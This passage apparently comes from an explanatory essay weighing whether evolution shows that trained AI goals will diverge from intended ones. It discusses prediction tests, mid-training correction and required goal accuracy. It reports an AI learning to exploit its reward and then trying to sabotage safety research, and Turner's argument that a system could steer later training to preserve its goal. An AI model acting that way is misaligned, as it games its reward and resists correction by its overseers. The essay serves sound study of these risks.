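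The strong claim also depends on how well designers can predict what a system will learn. Simplicia thinks that aliens observing early humans could have foreseen that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of their genes. This is easy to say afterwards, so a better test is to make the prediction first, as Barnett did when he proposed the keys-and-chests game before anyone had built it. But he chose the proxy himself and put it in a tiny world, so his success is weak evidence that designers could predict the goals of a large model.

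Designers can also correct a model partway through training, by stopping the training, relabeling examples or adding new ones, whereas evolution never corrects a person's learning partway through life. This helps only if the designers notice that the model has learned the wrong lesson. Doomimir replies that early humans, too, would have looked successful by evolution's standard, and that developers have trained their systems to seem good to the developers themselves.

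Doomimir and Simplicia also disagree about how accurate an AI's goals have to be. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires specifying 100 bits of information about those goals. A random choice would then succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and getting a few bits right would hardly help. Simplicia suspects that an approximation could preserve much of what people value. No experiment has measured the required accuracy, and it can't be inferred from human evolution.

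The evidence on whether greater ability makes departures from the intended goal worse is mixed. The tree-chopping agent did serious damage only after it became skilled, but in the option A experiments the larger Qwen models mostly did not pick up the bias. Turner argues that a system that comes to care about the intended goal early would have a reason to steer its later training to preserve that goal. He admits that this safety argument is not airtight, and a system with the wrong goal would have the same reason to preserve it.

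Anthropic's 2025 experiment on coding tasks comes closer to supporting the strong claim, because a model that learned to exploit its reward also tried to sabotage safety research. But the researchers had supplied the exploits, and found ways to reduce the wider misbehaviour. A more informative experiment would train a series of increasingly capable models on the same objective, with a correct reward, and measure how far each departs from that objective in new settings. If the departures kept growing despite more varied training, that would support the strong claim without relying on evolution.
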